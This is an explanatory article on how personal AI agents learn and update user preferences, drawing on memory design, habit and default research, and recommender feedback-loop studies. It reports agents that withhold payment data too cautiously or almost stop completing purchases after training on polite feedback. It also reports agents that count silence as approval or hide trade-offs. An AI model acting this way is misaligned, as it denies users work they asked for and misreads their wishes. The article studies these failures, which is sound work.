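# How personal AI agents should handle changing preferences and one-off exceptions

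## What is a delegated personal agent, and what does it know about its user?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user across many sessions and keeps a memory of that user. It books flights, orders groceries, moves meetings and answers routine email, usually from a short request in ordinary language. The agents on the market in 2026 run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and connect the model to a web browser, the user's accounts and often a means of payment. Users delegate both the task and the small choices within it that they leave unspecified.

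An agent makes those choices from what it has learned about its user. Learning about people is difficult because they change their minds, often without saying so, and because they make exceptions, asking for something unusual once without meaning to change the rule. Suppose an agent books flights for someone who has usually taken aisle seats, and today that person asks for a window seat. The agent can't tell from that request alone whether the person has changed their mind or is making an exception.

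### Acting, persisting and filling gaps

A chatbot produces text and leaves the user to act on it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to show how an agent differs: a chatbot can help with the wording, whereas an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. A recommender, the software that ranks films on a streaming site or products in a shop, resembles a personal agent in that it also learns from behaviour, but the user still makes the choice. Users can scroll past a bad recommendation, but an agent that guesses wrong may already have bought a nonrefundable ticket.

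Agents also work on a task for hours or weeks while the user does something else, and they carry information from one task to the next. This information matters because requests are so incomplete. "Book me the 9 a.m. to Denver on Thursday" leaves out the seat, the fare class, and which card to use. The agent has to fill in each of these details, and asking about every one would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

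*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a personalized agent as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s, h, p). The action *a* depends on the outside situation *s* (the request, the flights on sale), the agent's working context *h* (retrieved memories, partial results) and a representation *p* of the user's preferences. Two people can type the same request and get different bookings because *p* differs between them. The agent has only an estimate of what the user wants, built from data about that user, and it acts on that estimate even if it is out of date. Its actions then shape the data behind the next estimate, so the agent can entrench an old habit.

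### The agents that reached the public

OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, became hugely popular in January 2026. According to the code history that Willison (2026) reproduces, its name changed that month from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. Binns (2026) explains that users install it on their own machines, message it through services such as WhatsApp and Discord, and have it manage calendars, summarise email and send reminders. Google announced Gemini Spark in May in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Spark runs in the cloud, works inside Gmail and Google Docs, and handles recurring jobs such as checking each month's credit card statement for hidden subscription fees. A week later, Google opened a beta to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. According to Google's *What's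 new for Gemini Spark* (2026), it extended the beta in July to the cheaper Pro plan in the US and to Ultra subscribers in most other countries, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the US. It sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates bills, and most people can use it for free. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents inside ChatGPT, each with its own cloud computer. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software among their jobs. OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans and had extended them to its $20-a-month tier by 2 December, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026).

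### Where the agent's knowledge comes from

An agent learns about its user from instructions, corrections and behaviour. An instruction ("always get me an aisle seat") is the clearest of these, though people rarely say when it should stop applying. A correction ("no, a window") comes after the agent has proposed or done something, and shows that the agent guessed wrong, but often not why. Behaviour covers everything the user does without meaning to instruct the agent, such as the flights they pick for themselves, the drafts they rewrite and how quickly they reply.

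Xu and colleagues divide preferences into explicit ones, which users state, and implicit ones, which the system infers. Explicit signals tend to be more informative, but they are sparse, so designers rely on inference. The system can draw on many sources. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An old airline confirmation in an inbox could therefore count as evidence of a seat preference, even if the airline assigned the seat.

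The survey also separates data by time. Historical data is what the agent holds before a task starts, and it gives a fairly stable picture of the user. Interaction data comes in during the task and reflects what the user wants at that moment. In the flight example, the historical data indicates a preference for aisle seats, but the user asked for a window seat today. The agent should normally follow today's request for this booking. But today's interaction data later becomes part of the historical data, and it is hard to decide what form it should take there.

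### The memory cycle: write, store, retrieve, apply

A language model doesn't carry facts about a user from one session to the next by itself. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model remembers only what the program saves to disk. Agent memory is therefore a cycle in which the system writes information down, stores it, retrieves it when it seems relevant to a later task, and applies it.

Saving memories has become steadily more automatic. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that ChatGPT's original memory, launched in April 2024, took notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and picks out what seems worth keeping. In 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system on that process. Users no longer have to ask the system to remember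 something, which is convenient, but it may also keep a remark they meant only for that day.

OpenClaw's version of storage and retrieval is easy to inspect, because it consists of plain text files:

- USER.md holds stable preferences and communication style, phrased as directives to the agent. The program loads it at the start of a session.
- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and the program loads it at the start of a session too.
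- Dated files hold each day's notes. A fresh session can pick up today's and yesterday's, and the agent has to search for anything older.

A background sweep then distils useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, as OpenClaw's documentation explains.

In such a system, the window request might appear in a daily note as "asked for a window seat, Denver flight, Thursday". That note accurately records one event, and within a couple of days it drops out of the agent's default view. If the sweep rewrites it as "prefers window seats", the date and destination disappear, and the agent reads the result as a rule at the start of every session. A careful sweep would leave the note where it was, but that depends on judging what the user meant, which the note alone doesn't show.

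The last step, applying, is where the user notices mistakes. In an example OpenAI gives from its own product, a user in Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation and later flies home. When the user then asks for take-out that is still open, an assistant with a stale memory works out that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests places there. An assistant can make the same mistake with preferences. *Over-application* here means using a stored preference where it does not apply or no longer holds.

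How often a user mentions something is a poor guide to whether an agent should store it. OpenAI advises users to rely on memory for recurring context and suggests leaving out one-off details. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), however, advertises an agent that can "act on details that person only mentioned once", such as a friend's dietary restrictions before a dinner party. Both positions are sensible for the cases they address, since a friend's nut allergy is worth remembering for years after one mention, while a request for a window seat may not be worth remembering after the trip.

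### Terms for what a user wants

A *standing preference* is a wish the agent applies to future tasks without being told again. A preference for aisle seats is one, whether the user stated it or the agent inferred it from past bookings. A *one-off exception* departs from a standing preference for one task or occasion and leaves the preference in force. *Preference drift* is a lasting change in what the user wants. It can be sudden, as after an injury, or so gradual that the user couldn't say when it happened.

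Every preference also has a *scope*, meaning the tasks, contexts and period it applies to. People seldom state it. Someone who says "I like the aisle seat" may be thinking of two-hour work flights and may never have considered a night flight to Tokyo. Much of the apparent inconsistency in a user's record probably comes from preferences recorded without their scope.

Preferences can also be divided into *content preferences*, about what the agent should choose, such as the seat, hotel or price limit, and *interaction preferences*, about how it should work with the user, especially when it should ask first. Makers already let users set some interaction preferences. Users can adjust how proactive Meta's Muse should be, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, and OpenAI has users define what a dot may do on its own. Google and Meta also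 design their agents to check with the user by default before spending money or sending email.

Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between "topical" preferences (interests and likes) and "behavioural" ones (tone, reasoning style and habits of interaction). They observe that behavioural preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more with context. These categories only roughly match content and interaction preferences, since a liking for short answers is behavioural but has little to do with permission. Still, the two kinds can change independently. For example, a user who switches from aisle to window seats may remain just as unwilling to answer questions about seats.

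### The aisle and the window

In the full version of the example, the agent has booked flights for this user over many months, mostly in aisle seats. The user asked for some of those seats, and the agent chose the others itself because aisle had become the pattern. Today the user asks for a flight to Denver and adds "window seat, please", without giving a reason. The window request could mean at least four things.

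| What the request might mean | For instance | Right seat today | Right seat next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lasting change | A bad knee has healed, and the user no longer needs the legroom | Window | Window |
| A reason peculiar to this trip | The user wants to see the Rockies from the air | Window | Aisle |
| A rule for one kind of trip | This is a night flight, and the user likes a wall to sleep against | Window | Window at night, aisle by day |
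| A slip | The user meant to type "aisle" | Aisle | Aisle |

The agent hardly needs to know which of these is true to make today's booking. A window seat is right unless the user made a mistake, which is unlikely and fairly easy to catch, since an agent that asks for approval before paying can show the seat along with the price. Such a request for permission to take a specific action is a *confirmation*, and it doesn't help with the right-hand column. To learn what the user wants next time, the agent would need more evidence or a *clarification*, which is a question about the wish itself.

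The night-flight reading is easy to overlook because the user's preferences haven't changed. If all the earlier flights were in the daytime, the user may always have wanted window seats at night, in which case the agent stored "aisle" too broadly. Changing the stored preference to "window" would then replace one overly broad rule with another.

An agent that relies too heavily on its record of a user's preferences treats every change as an exception. If a user who usually sits on the aisle asks for a window seat, the agent books it but goes back to the aisle next time, so a user whose preference has really changed has to repeat the request on every trip. An agent that updates too quickly turns a one-time wish to see the mountains into a rule, and some weeks later it books a window seat on a flight for which the user never mentioned seating. The first agent applies the old preference too broadly,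 and the second does the same with the new one.

A rough calculation shows why no fixed habit avoids both errors. Ignoring slips and night flights, let *q* be the probability that the request marks a lasting change, and suppose that either error would last for *n* flights before the user corrected it. Keeping the old record then leads to *q* × *n* wrong seats on average, and overwriting it leads to (1 − *q*) × *n*, so overwriting is better only when *q* is above one half. For most single, unexplained requests, *q* seems unlikely to be that high, though it would be much higher for a user who had also asked for windows on the last three flights.

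The assumption of equal *n* is doubtful too. A user who has changed their mind will probably state the new preference again, giving the agent another chance to update. But a user who asked for a window seat as a one-off exception has no reason to think about seats on the next booking, and may not discover until they board that the agent now books window seats by default.

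## How well does past behaviour show what a person wants?

An agent that infers "prefers aisle seats" from a year of bookings assumes that people choose what they prefer, so their preferences can be inferred from their choices. Economists call this assumption *revealed preference*. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms rely on it almost everywhere, since they infer what users want from what users do.

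Past behaviour is often a reasonable guide to what a person wants. Someone who has paid extra for an aisle seat on ten flights almost certainly likes aisle seats. But a list of bookings supports that conclusion only if the user made the choices, had real alternatives, gave them some thought and would still stand by them.

Sometimes the record leaves out what the agent needs to know. A user who books late may find only aisle and middle seats left, in which case choosing the aisle shows only that they prefer it to the middle. A year of budget hotels may reflect an employer's price cap. If a couple shares an airline account and one partner flies far more often, the agent will find a clear seat preference that is wrong for the other. An agent can reduce these errors by noting which options were available and who was travelling, though old booking confirmations often don't show the available options.

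Better records won't help as much when the right person chose freely and the choice is still misleading.

### Habit

Psychologists define a habit as a response that a familiar setting triggers because the person has often responded that way there before. In *Habits*, Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) cite diary studies that found much of everyday action to be habitual repetition.

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues tested whether people keep up a habit when they dislike the result. They gave free popcorn to 98 people at a campus cinema, supposedly as part of a study of film preferences. Some boxes held popcorn made an hour earlier, and others held seven-day-old popcorn. Participants watched 15 minutes of trailers, and the researchers weighed the boxes before and after. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone then rated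 the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

People disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they had the habit. In the cinema, those with weak popcorn habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. Those with strong habits ate about 63% of the box, with no statistically significant difference between stale and fresh. In the meeting room, away from the usual setting, people with equally strong habits did act on their dislike, eating about 23 points less when the popcorn was stale.

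A second experiment, with 89 people, kept everyone in the cinema but made some eat with their non-dominant hand. Participants with strong habits who used their usual hand ate the stale popcorn as readily as the fresh, as before. Those using the other hand ate about 13 points less of it, although that difference was not quite statistically significant.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the first experiment, the strong-habit group did not eat significantly less popcorn when it was stale, but the results are compatible with a drop of as much as 23 points. The overall pattern was significant at the usual 5% level in both experiments, though only narrowly in the first, and it was no longer significant in either once the researchers allowed for how much people liked the popcorn. It is safer to conclude that habit weakens the link between liking and behaviour in familiar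 settings, but that two small experiments are not enough to establish by how much.

The twentieth repetition of a choice in the same setting may give a personal agent little new evidence of what the user wants. A user who always books through the same airline's app may tap the same part of the seat map without thinking. A choice made on an unfamiliar site, or one that breaks the pattern, probably took more thought. The agent therefore has reason to take a request for a window seat seriously as a sign of what the user wants today, even if the user has chosen other seats many times before.

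### Defaults and inertia

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a switch to automatic enrolment in a 401(k), the standard American workplace pension plan. After the switch, new employees were in the plan unless they opted out, and participation was significantly higher. The more telling result for an agent is that a substantial fraction of participants hired under automatic enrolment kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few employees had picked when they had to choose for themselves.

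An observer with only the later records would conclude that many employees liked that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. Unlike employees who kept the default through inertia, those who took it as advice made a decision of sorts, but they decided to trust their employer, so it is little evidence of what they thought of the fund.

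Inertia can also preserve a choice that the person once made deliberately. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied employees' choices at a large American firm that replaced most of its health plans and required everyone to choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan. Prices then changed sharply, so Handel could compare two groups of new employees who were almost identical in age, income and other characteristics. One group joined after the price change and had to choose at the new prices. The other had joined a year earlier and could keep their old plan without choosing again.

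Among employees choosing for the first time, 11% took the most comprehensive of the firm's main plans, which had become more expensive. Among those who had joined a year earlier, 20% were still in it. Because the groups were so similar, most of that gap probably reflects inertia rather than a stronger preference for the plan. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), a plain-language account of the research, Handel estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

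Health insurance is complicated and tedious to compare, so inertia may well be weaker for a seat that takes one tap to change, though people also have less reason to bother changing a seat. Either way, an agent should count an active choice differently from an untouched default.

An active choice can be much stronger evidence of a preference than a default left unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an airline preselects aisle seats. Users who prefer the aisle always keep them, and users who prefer the window keep them 80% of the time because they don't bother to switch. One kept seat is then only 1.25 times as likely from someone who prefers the aisle as from someone who prefers the window (1 ÷ 0.8). Ten kept seats give a ratio of about 9, but only if the user made a fresh decision each time, and someone who ignored the seat map in March probably ignored it in April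 too. Now suppose the airline preselects nothing and users pick the seat they prefer 95% of the time. A single aisle choice gives a ratio of 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so it is better evidence than all ten kept seats.

### Choosing what one would rather not want

People also make active choices they regret. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

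They turn this into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

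Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending that time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The authors call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* in lost time and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

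- expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Moreishness therefore makes visits longer and worse. The table shows this for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Average items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No moreishness (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 5 |
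| Some moreishness (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5) | 6 | 4 |
| High moreishness (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Just short of driving the user away (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| More lasting interest, no moreishness (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows describe visits of the same average length, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth more than any other visit in the table. A platform can't tell from visit length alone which of the two it is providing. The model's main result is that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that produces the most use leaves the user no better off than if they had never visited. If the content were any more moreish, the user would quit.

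In this model, heavy use is not always a bad sign. When a platform improves the quality of its content, use and benefit rise together. When quality and moreishness both increase, use and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones. A user who enjoys an evening of silly videos and doesn't regret it might disagree with that assumption.

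Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also applies to personal agents, because the platform they assume is designed only to benefit its users and still goes wrong by treating their behaviour as their preferences. They point out that a browser plug-in re-ranking content on the user's behalf would have the same problem. So would an agent that does the weekly grocery order and buys more crisps whenever the last bag has run out. Choosing a seat is an easier case, since hardly anyone takes an aisle seat on impulse and regrets it. The risk is greatest for food, shopping and entertainment, where a user may even have set a rule against their own impulses.

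### Predicting permissions from earlier decisions

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an agent can rely on past decisions for one interaction preference: which personal data it may share with outside services without asking. In the study, 205 people in the US trained an imaginary personal assistant by each answering 20 questions about tasks such as booking travel or handling taxes. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

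The researchers then tried to predict the answers. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a participant's earlier decisions along with their age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. They added recommendations drawn from participants who had made similar decisions. The combined system correctly predicted 85.1% of the decisions it hadn't been shown.

For comparison, a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because participants had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test. The system scored 66.9% when it had no earlier decisions from the participant and relied on the personal details. With decisions from one to four earlier questions, it scored 77.7%. It could reach 94.4% by answering only when it was highly confident, but then it left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

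Accuracy varied widely between participants, averaging 97.6% for the fifth whom the system predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth whom it predicted worst. People whose decisions varied between areas of life were harder to predict. One participant was generally happy to share data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for social, financial and shopping tasks. The system was right about that person 49% of the time, apparently because it carried over patterns from one group of tasks to the other. This is a problem of scope, since the person's answers make sense once the agent takes the type of task into account.

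The system also did poorly on payment details, with 59.1% accuracy. Most of its errors came from withholding these details, which it did in 87.5% of the cases where the participant would have shared them. An agent this cautious would often fail to buy a ticket for its user.

The test was easier than a real agent's job in two ways. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of participants' responses on average. They left out every answer that applied to one occasion, so the 85.1% doesn't measure how well a system can handle one-off exceptions. Participants also gave all their answers in a single session of about 18 minutes, so their preferences had almost no time to change.

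An agent that perfectly predicts a person's decisions can still repeat their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. An agent that learned from those decisions would keep sharing data that the user might have withheld had they known the task didn't need it.

### When to trust behaviour and when to trust words

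People's own accounts of what they want can mislead too. Before the popcorn experiments, Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said that it tasted good or something close to it. For people with strong habits, taste mattered much less in the experiments than those answers suggest. In the permission study, general descriptions of a person were a worse guide than a fixed guess, while a few of the person's decisions about imaginary tasks helped a great deal. Because the tasks were imaginary, the study compared general self-descriptions with specific choices, not with real behaviour.

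Behaviour also shows trade-offs that people seldom put into words. A user may say "I prefer direct flights" and mean it, but only their bookings show that they'll accept a stop to save $200 and won't to save $40. Habits, too, may still reflect what a person wants. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, argues that habits help people achieve long-term goals and keep up behaviour they want. Someone who worked out years ago that aisle seats suit them doesn't need to reconsider on every trip.

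So behaviour deserves more weight when the user actively chose between real alternatives, especially if they gave something up to make that choice, and when the only competing evidence is a vague statement about what they are like. What the user says deserves more weight when it is recent and about the matter at hand. The popcorn eaters' general explanations were unreliable, but when the researchers asked about the popcorn in front of them, even the habitual eaters who had gone on eating it rated the stale popcorn as worse. What the user says also deserves more weight when temptation is strong, or when their circumstances have just changed and there is no new behaviour to learn from yet.

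Suppose the traveller's record contains twenty aisle seats, but the agent itself chose fifteen of them because aisle had become the pattern. Those fifteen are not independent evidence of what the traveller likes. The traveller asked for the other five, but one of those may have been on a flight where the only other seats left were in the middle. That leaves four real choices of aisle over window. Today's request for a window seat is also a real choice, and the most recent one. The aisle is still the better guess for the next trip, but the evidence is closer to four against one than to twenty against one.

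## Can an agent lock its user into old habits?

If an agent treats the fifteen aisle seats it chose as evidence of what the traveller likes, it is learning from its own decisions. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's choices shape the behaviour it then learns from. The danger is *lock-in*, where an old choice continues because the agent keeps making it, whether or not the user still wants it.

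Researchers have studied such feedback loops mostly in recommender systems. Their models show how a loop can narrow what people see, and perhaps what they like, but the evidence from real users is much more mixed.

### How a recommender learns from itself

A video site goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. The system estimates the user's interests from past behaviour.
2. It shows the items with the highest estimates.
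3. The user clicks on some of them and ignores the rest.
4. The system adds this response to its data and updates its estimates.

Users can only click on what they see. Someone who likes cooking and astronomy equally, but happened to watch three cooking videos first, gets a page mostly about cooking. Most of their next clicks are then on cooking too, so the system's estimate looks right.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) adds the possibility that the cycle changes the user as well as the data. In its model, the user's interest in an item *a* at step *t* is a number μₜ(*a*), positive if they like the item and negative if they don't. The system shows some items, the user gives feedback, and the user's next interest can depend on their current interest, the items shown and the feedback.

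Interests are *degenerate* in this model if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Writing ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ for the distance between current and initial interests, Jiang and colleagues define two versions:

- Weak degeneracy means that the distance keeps passing every limit, though it may shrink again in between (lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞).
- Strong degeneracy means that the distance grows without limit and interests never come back (lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞).

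Weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions. Roughly, it occurs if the system keeps showing an item and interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, while interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. Degeneracy is strong if, in addition, the change in interest at each step is limited in size and very high or very low interest tends to become more extreme by at least a fixed amount per step.

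Their simulation shows why this happens. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest in it. For an item that grows on the user, a click raises interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. If δ is 0.01 and interest is 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so interest rises by about 0.005 on average each time the item appears. If interest is −1, it falls by the same amount on average. When systems had to choose five of 100 items to show, all except one that picked at random soon narrowed their choices to the five items that repetition reinforced most.

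Three features of the recommender affected the speed:

- **Accuracy.** A system that knew the user's interests exactly pushed them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them.
- **Exploration**, meaning that the system sometimes shows items other than its best guess. More exploration generally slowed the process, but a little randomness sped up the perfectly informed system, because it stumbled on items that reinforced themselves faster. With a fixed set of items, even random recommendations led to degeneracy eventually.
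- **New items.** A steady supply stopped degeneracy in the systems that explored, but not in the perfectly informed ones.

The last finding doesn't fit the flight example well, because new restaurants open every month, while the choice of aircraft seat is limited to window, aisle or middle.

### Tastes that move and tastes that stay put

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe the change in taste geometrically. A user's preferences are an arrow *p* of length 1, and each item is an arrow *q* of length 1. The product *p*·*q* measures how much the user likes the item, from −1 to 1. After the user consumes it, their preferences become

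*p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards things they like and away from things they dislike, and the stronger the feeling, the bigger the move.

Suppose a system keeps recommending one item that the user moderately likes, with *p*·*q* = 0.5. If η is 0.1, the formula gives a liking of 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. The system's ratings keep rising, although it has not searched for an item the user would have liked more at the start. Dean and Morgenstern show that repeatedly recommending almost any item the user initially likes has this effect. They call the result "mode collapse," in which people with different tastes end up clustered around whichever items the system happened to show them.

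Lock-in can occur even when tastes don't change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced. Their benchmark was an ideal system that knew what each user would enjoy.

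When the system was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike in what they consumed, but the effect then faded. When it was retrained repeatedly, their behaviour kept growing more alike, beyond the level seen under the ideal system, without a matching gain in how much they enjoyed the items. Users who benefited less from the system tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

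This model is more relevant for an agent that books seats. Repeatedly booking aisle seats is unlikely to make a user like them more, but the bookings still accumulate in the record. A process closer to Dean and Morgenstern's is plausible for food, music or news, where familiarity can change what people enjoy.

### Evidence from real platforms

Netflix subscribers watched a wider range of titles when the recommender improved, the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy sped up narrowing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. Subscribers with the improved version played 1.2% more distinct titles, although their total plays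 rose by only about 0.6%. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

Aridor and colleagues think this happened because a weak recommender suggests hits when it has little data about a user, while a better one can find less obvious titles that suit them. That doesn't refute the model of Jiang and colleagues, which concerns changes in taste over a long period. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of about two months of improvements to the recommender, not the effect of having one at all. All the experiment's authors worked for Netflix.

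Other field evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which the range of films that users saw and chose narrowed over time. They also cite Bakshy, Messing and Adamic's finding that Facebook users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites music-streaming research that found listening became less diverse, and a large experiment that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes.

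Barlacchi and colleagues suspected that some of the conflict comes from when researchers measure. They simulated two years of choices, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, and varied how often users followed recommendations. By the end, users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied consumption, especially in music. But variety fell over time within each group, apparently even among users who never followed recommendations, so part of the decline must come from how the simulated users choose for themselves.

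Some newer simulations use a language model, rather than a formula, to play the user. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), up to 20,000 simulated users chose products over 15 cycles, and the recommender retrained after each cycle. Recommenders that generate a code for the next item, as a language model generates text, generally kept the range of products wider than older designs did, but the range still narrowed. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), variety dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes a test on live services. Simulated users opened new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili, and the variety of recommended videos fell as they watched.

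Simulated users are convenient stand-ins for real ones, but they may be too compliant. Yang and colleagues' simulated shoppers had to pick one item from every list, whereas a bored person can close the app or look elsewhere. The evidence as a whole suggests that narrowing can happen but depends heavily on the system and the user. It doesn't support a general rule that personalisation traps people.

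### What changes when the agent makes the choice

The Netflix results offer little reassurance about agents, because Netflix users can show the system that it is wrong. They can scroll down, search for something else or stop watching after ten minutes. Personal agents can have the same kind of feedback loop but give users fewer ways to correct it. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a design in which the agent adds what it learns from the user's feedback to the memory that shapes its next response. Whether such an agent locks in old habits then depends on what it counts as feedback.

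When an agent presents a finished booking, the user sees only the seat it chose. They may never see that a window seat was available at the same price, so accepting the aisle seat doesn't show that they prefer it. Asking the user to confirm the booking only partly solves this, because someone who approves a flight at the right time and price is agreeing to the whole package and may not have looked at the seat.

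An agent can treat a stored preference for short answers as permission to choose for the user, and leave out alternatives the user never asked it to hide. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five language models questions on 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With neutral memories, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0–3% of answers. After Cahyono added a memory that the user prefers short, simple answers, the rate was 38% for the worst model, 33% for the next and 3% for the best.

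Silence also means something different when an agent acts for the user. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, ignoring an item after seeing it counts against that item. If an agent books something and the user says nothing, the obvious reading is that all went well, so silence counts in favour of the choice. The agent then counts approval from every user who is busy, hasn't noticed, or doesn't think a change is worth the trouble.

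Developers already treat some indirect signals as approval. A labelling scheme for coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts it as mildly positive if the user builds on the agent's output. That makes sense for code the user has just read, but a traveller who replies "now find me a hotel near the airport" is building on the booking without having said anything about the seat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests learning when to ask for approval, so that an agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. That is harmless for web searches, but if the agent stopped asking about seats, the user would lose a chance to object.

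### Four approvals for every correction

Suppose the traveller now wants a window seat on every flight, but the agent keeps booking the aisle. The traveller corrects one booking in five, perhaps because they usually don't check the seat until it is too late to change it.

If the agent counts silence as approval, and a traveller who never wants an aisle seat corrects only one aisle booking in five, the agent will estimate an 80% preference for aisle seats. More bookings make the agent more certain of this wrong estimate, because the usual margin of error shrinks from about 18 percentage points after 20 bookings to about 8 after 100. If the traveller gets tired of complaining and corrects only one booking in ten, the estimate rises to 90%.

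The agent has measured how often the traveller complains. That rate is the share of trips on which they want a window multiplied by the share of unwanted aisle seats they bother to correct. Very different users can produce the same log:

| User | Wants a window | Corrects an unwanted aisle seat | Corrections per 100 bookings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has switched to windows and seldom complains | 100% of trips | 20% of the time | 20 |
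| Wants a window on some trips | 40% of trips | 50% of the time | 20 |
| Usually likes the aisle and always speaks up | 20% of trips | 100% of the time | 20 |

An agent that allows for this can learn more from the same events. Suppose it compares two possible users, again with invented numbers. One always wants a window and corrects 20% of aisle bookings. The other likes the aisle and asks to change only 2% of them. Silence is about 1.2 times as likely from the aisle user (0.98 ÷ 0.8), while a correction is ten times as likely from the window user (0.2 ÷ 0.02). Four silences and one correction favour the window by about 4.4 to 1. But the result depends on how common exceptions are. If the aisle user asks to change 10% of aisle bookings, the same five events favour the window by only about 1.25 to 1.

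*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant learns from people who are too polite to complain. A small language model shopped for simulated users by day and trained every night on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful from the users' reactions. In one case the assistant failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave that reaction the top score. After training on one to three such failures on the first night, three of the five assistants tested this way almost stopped buying anything and never recovered.

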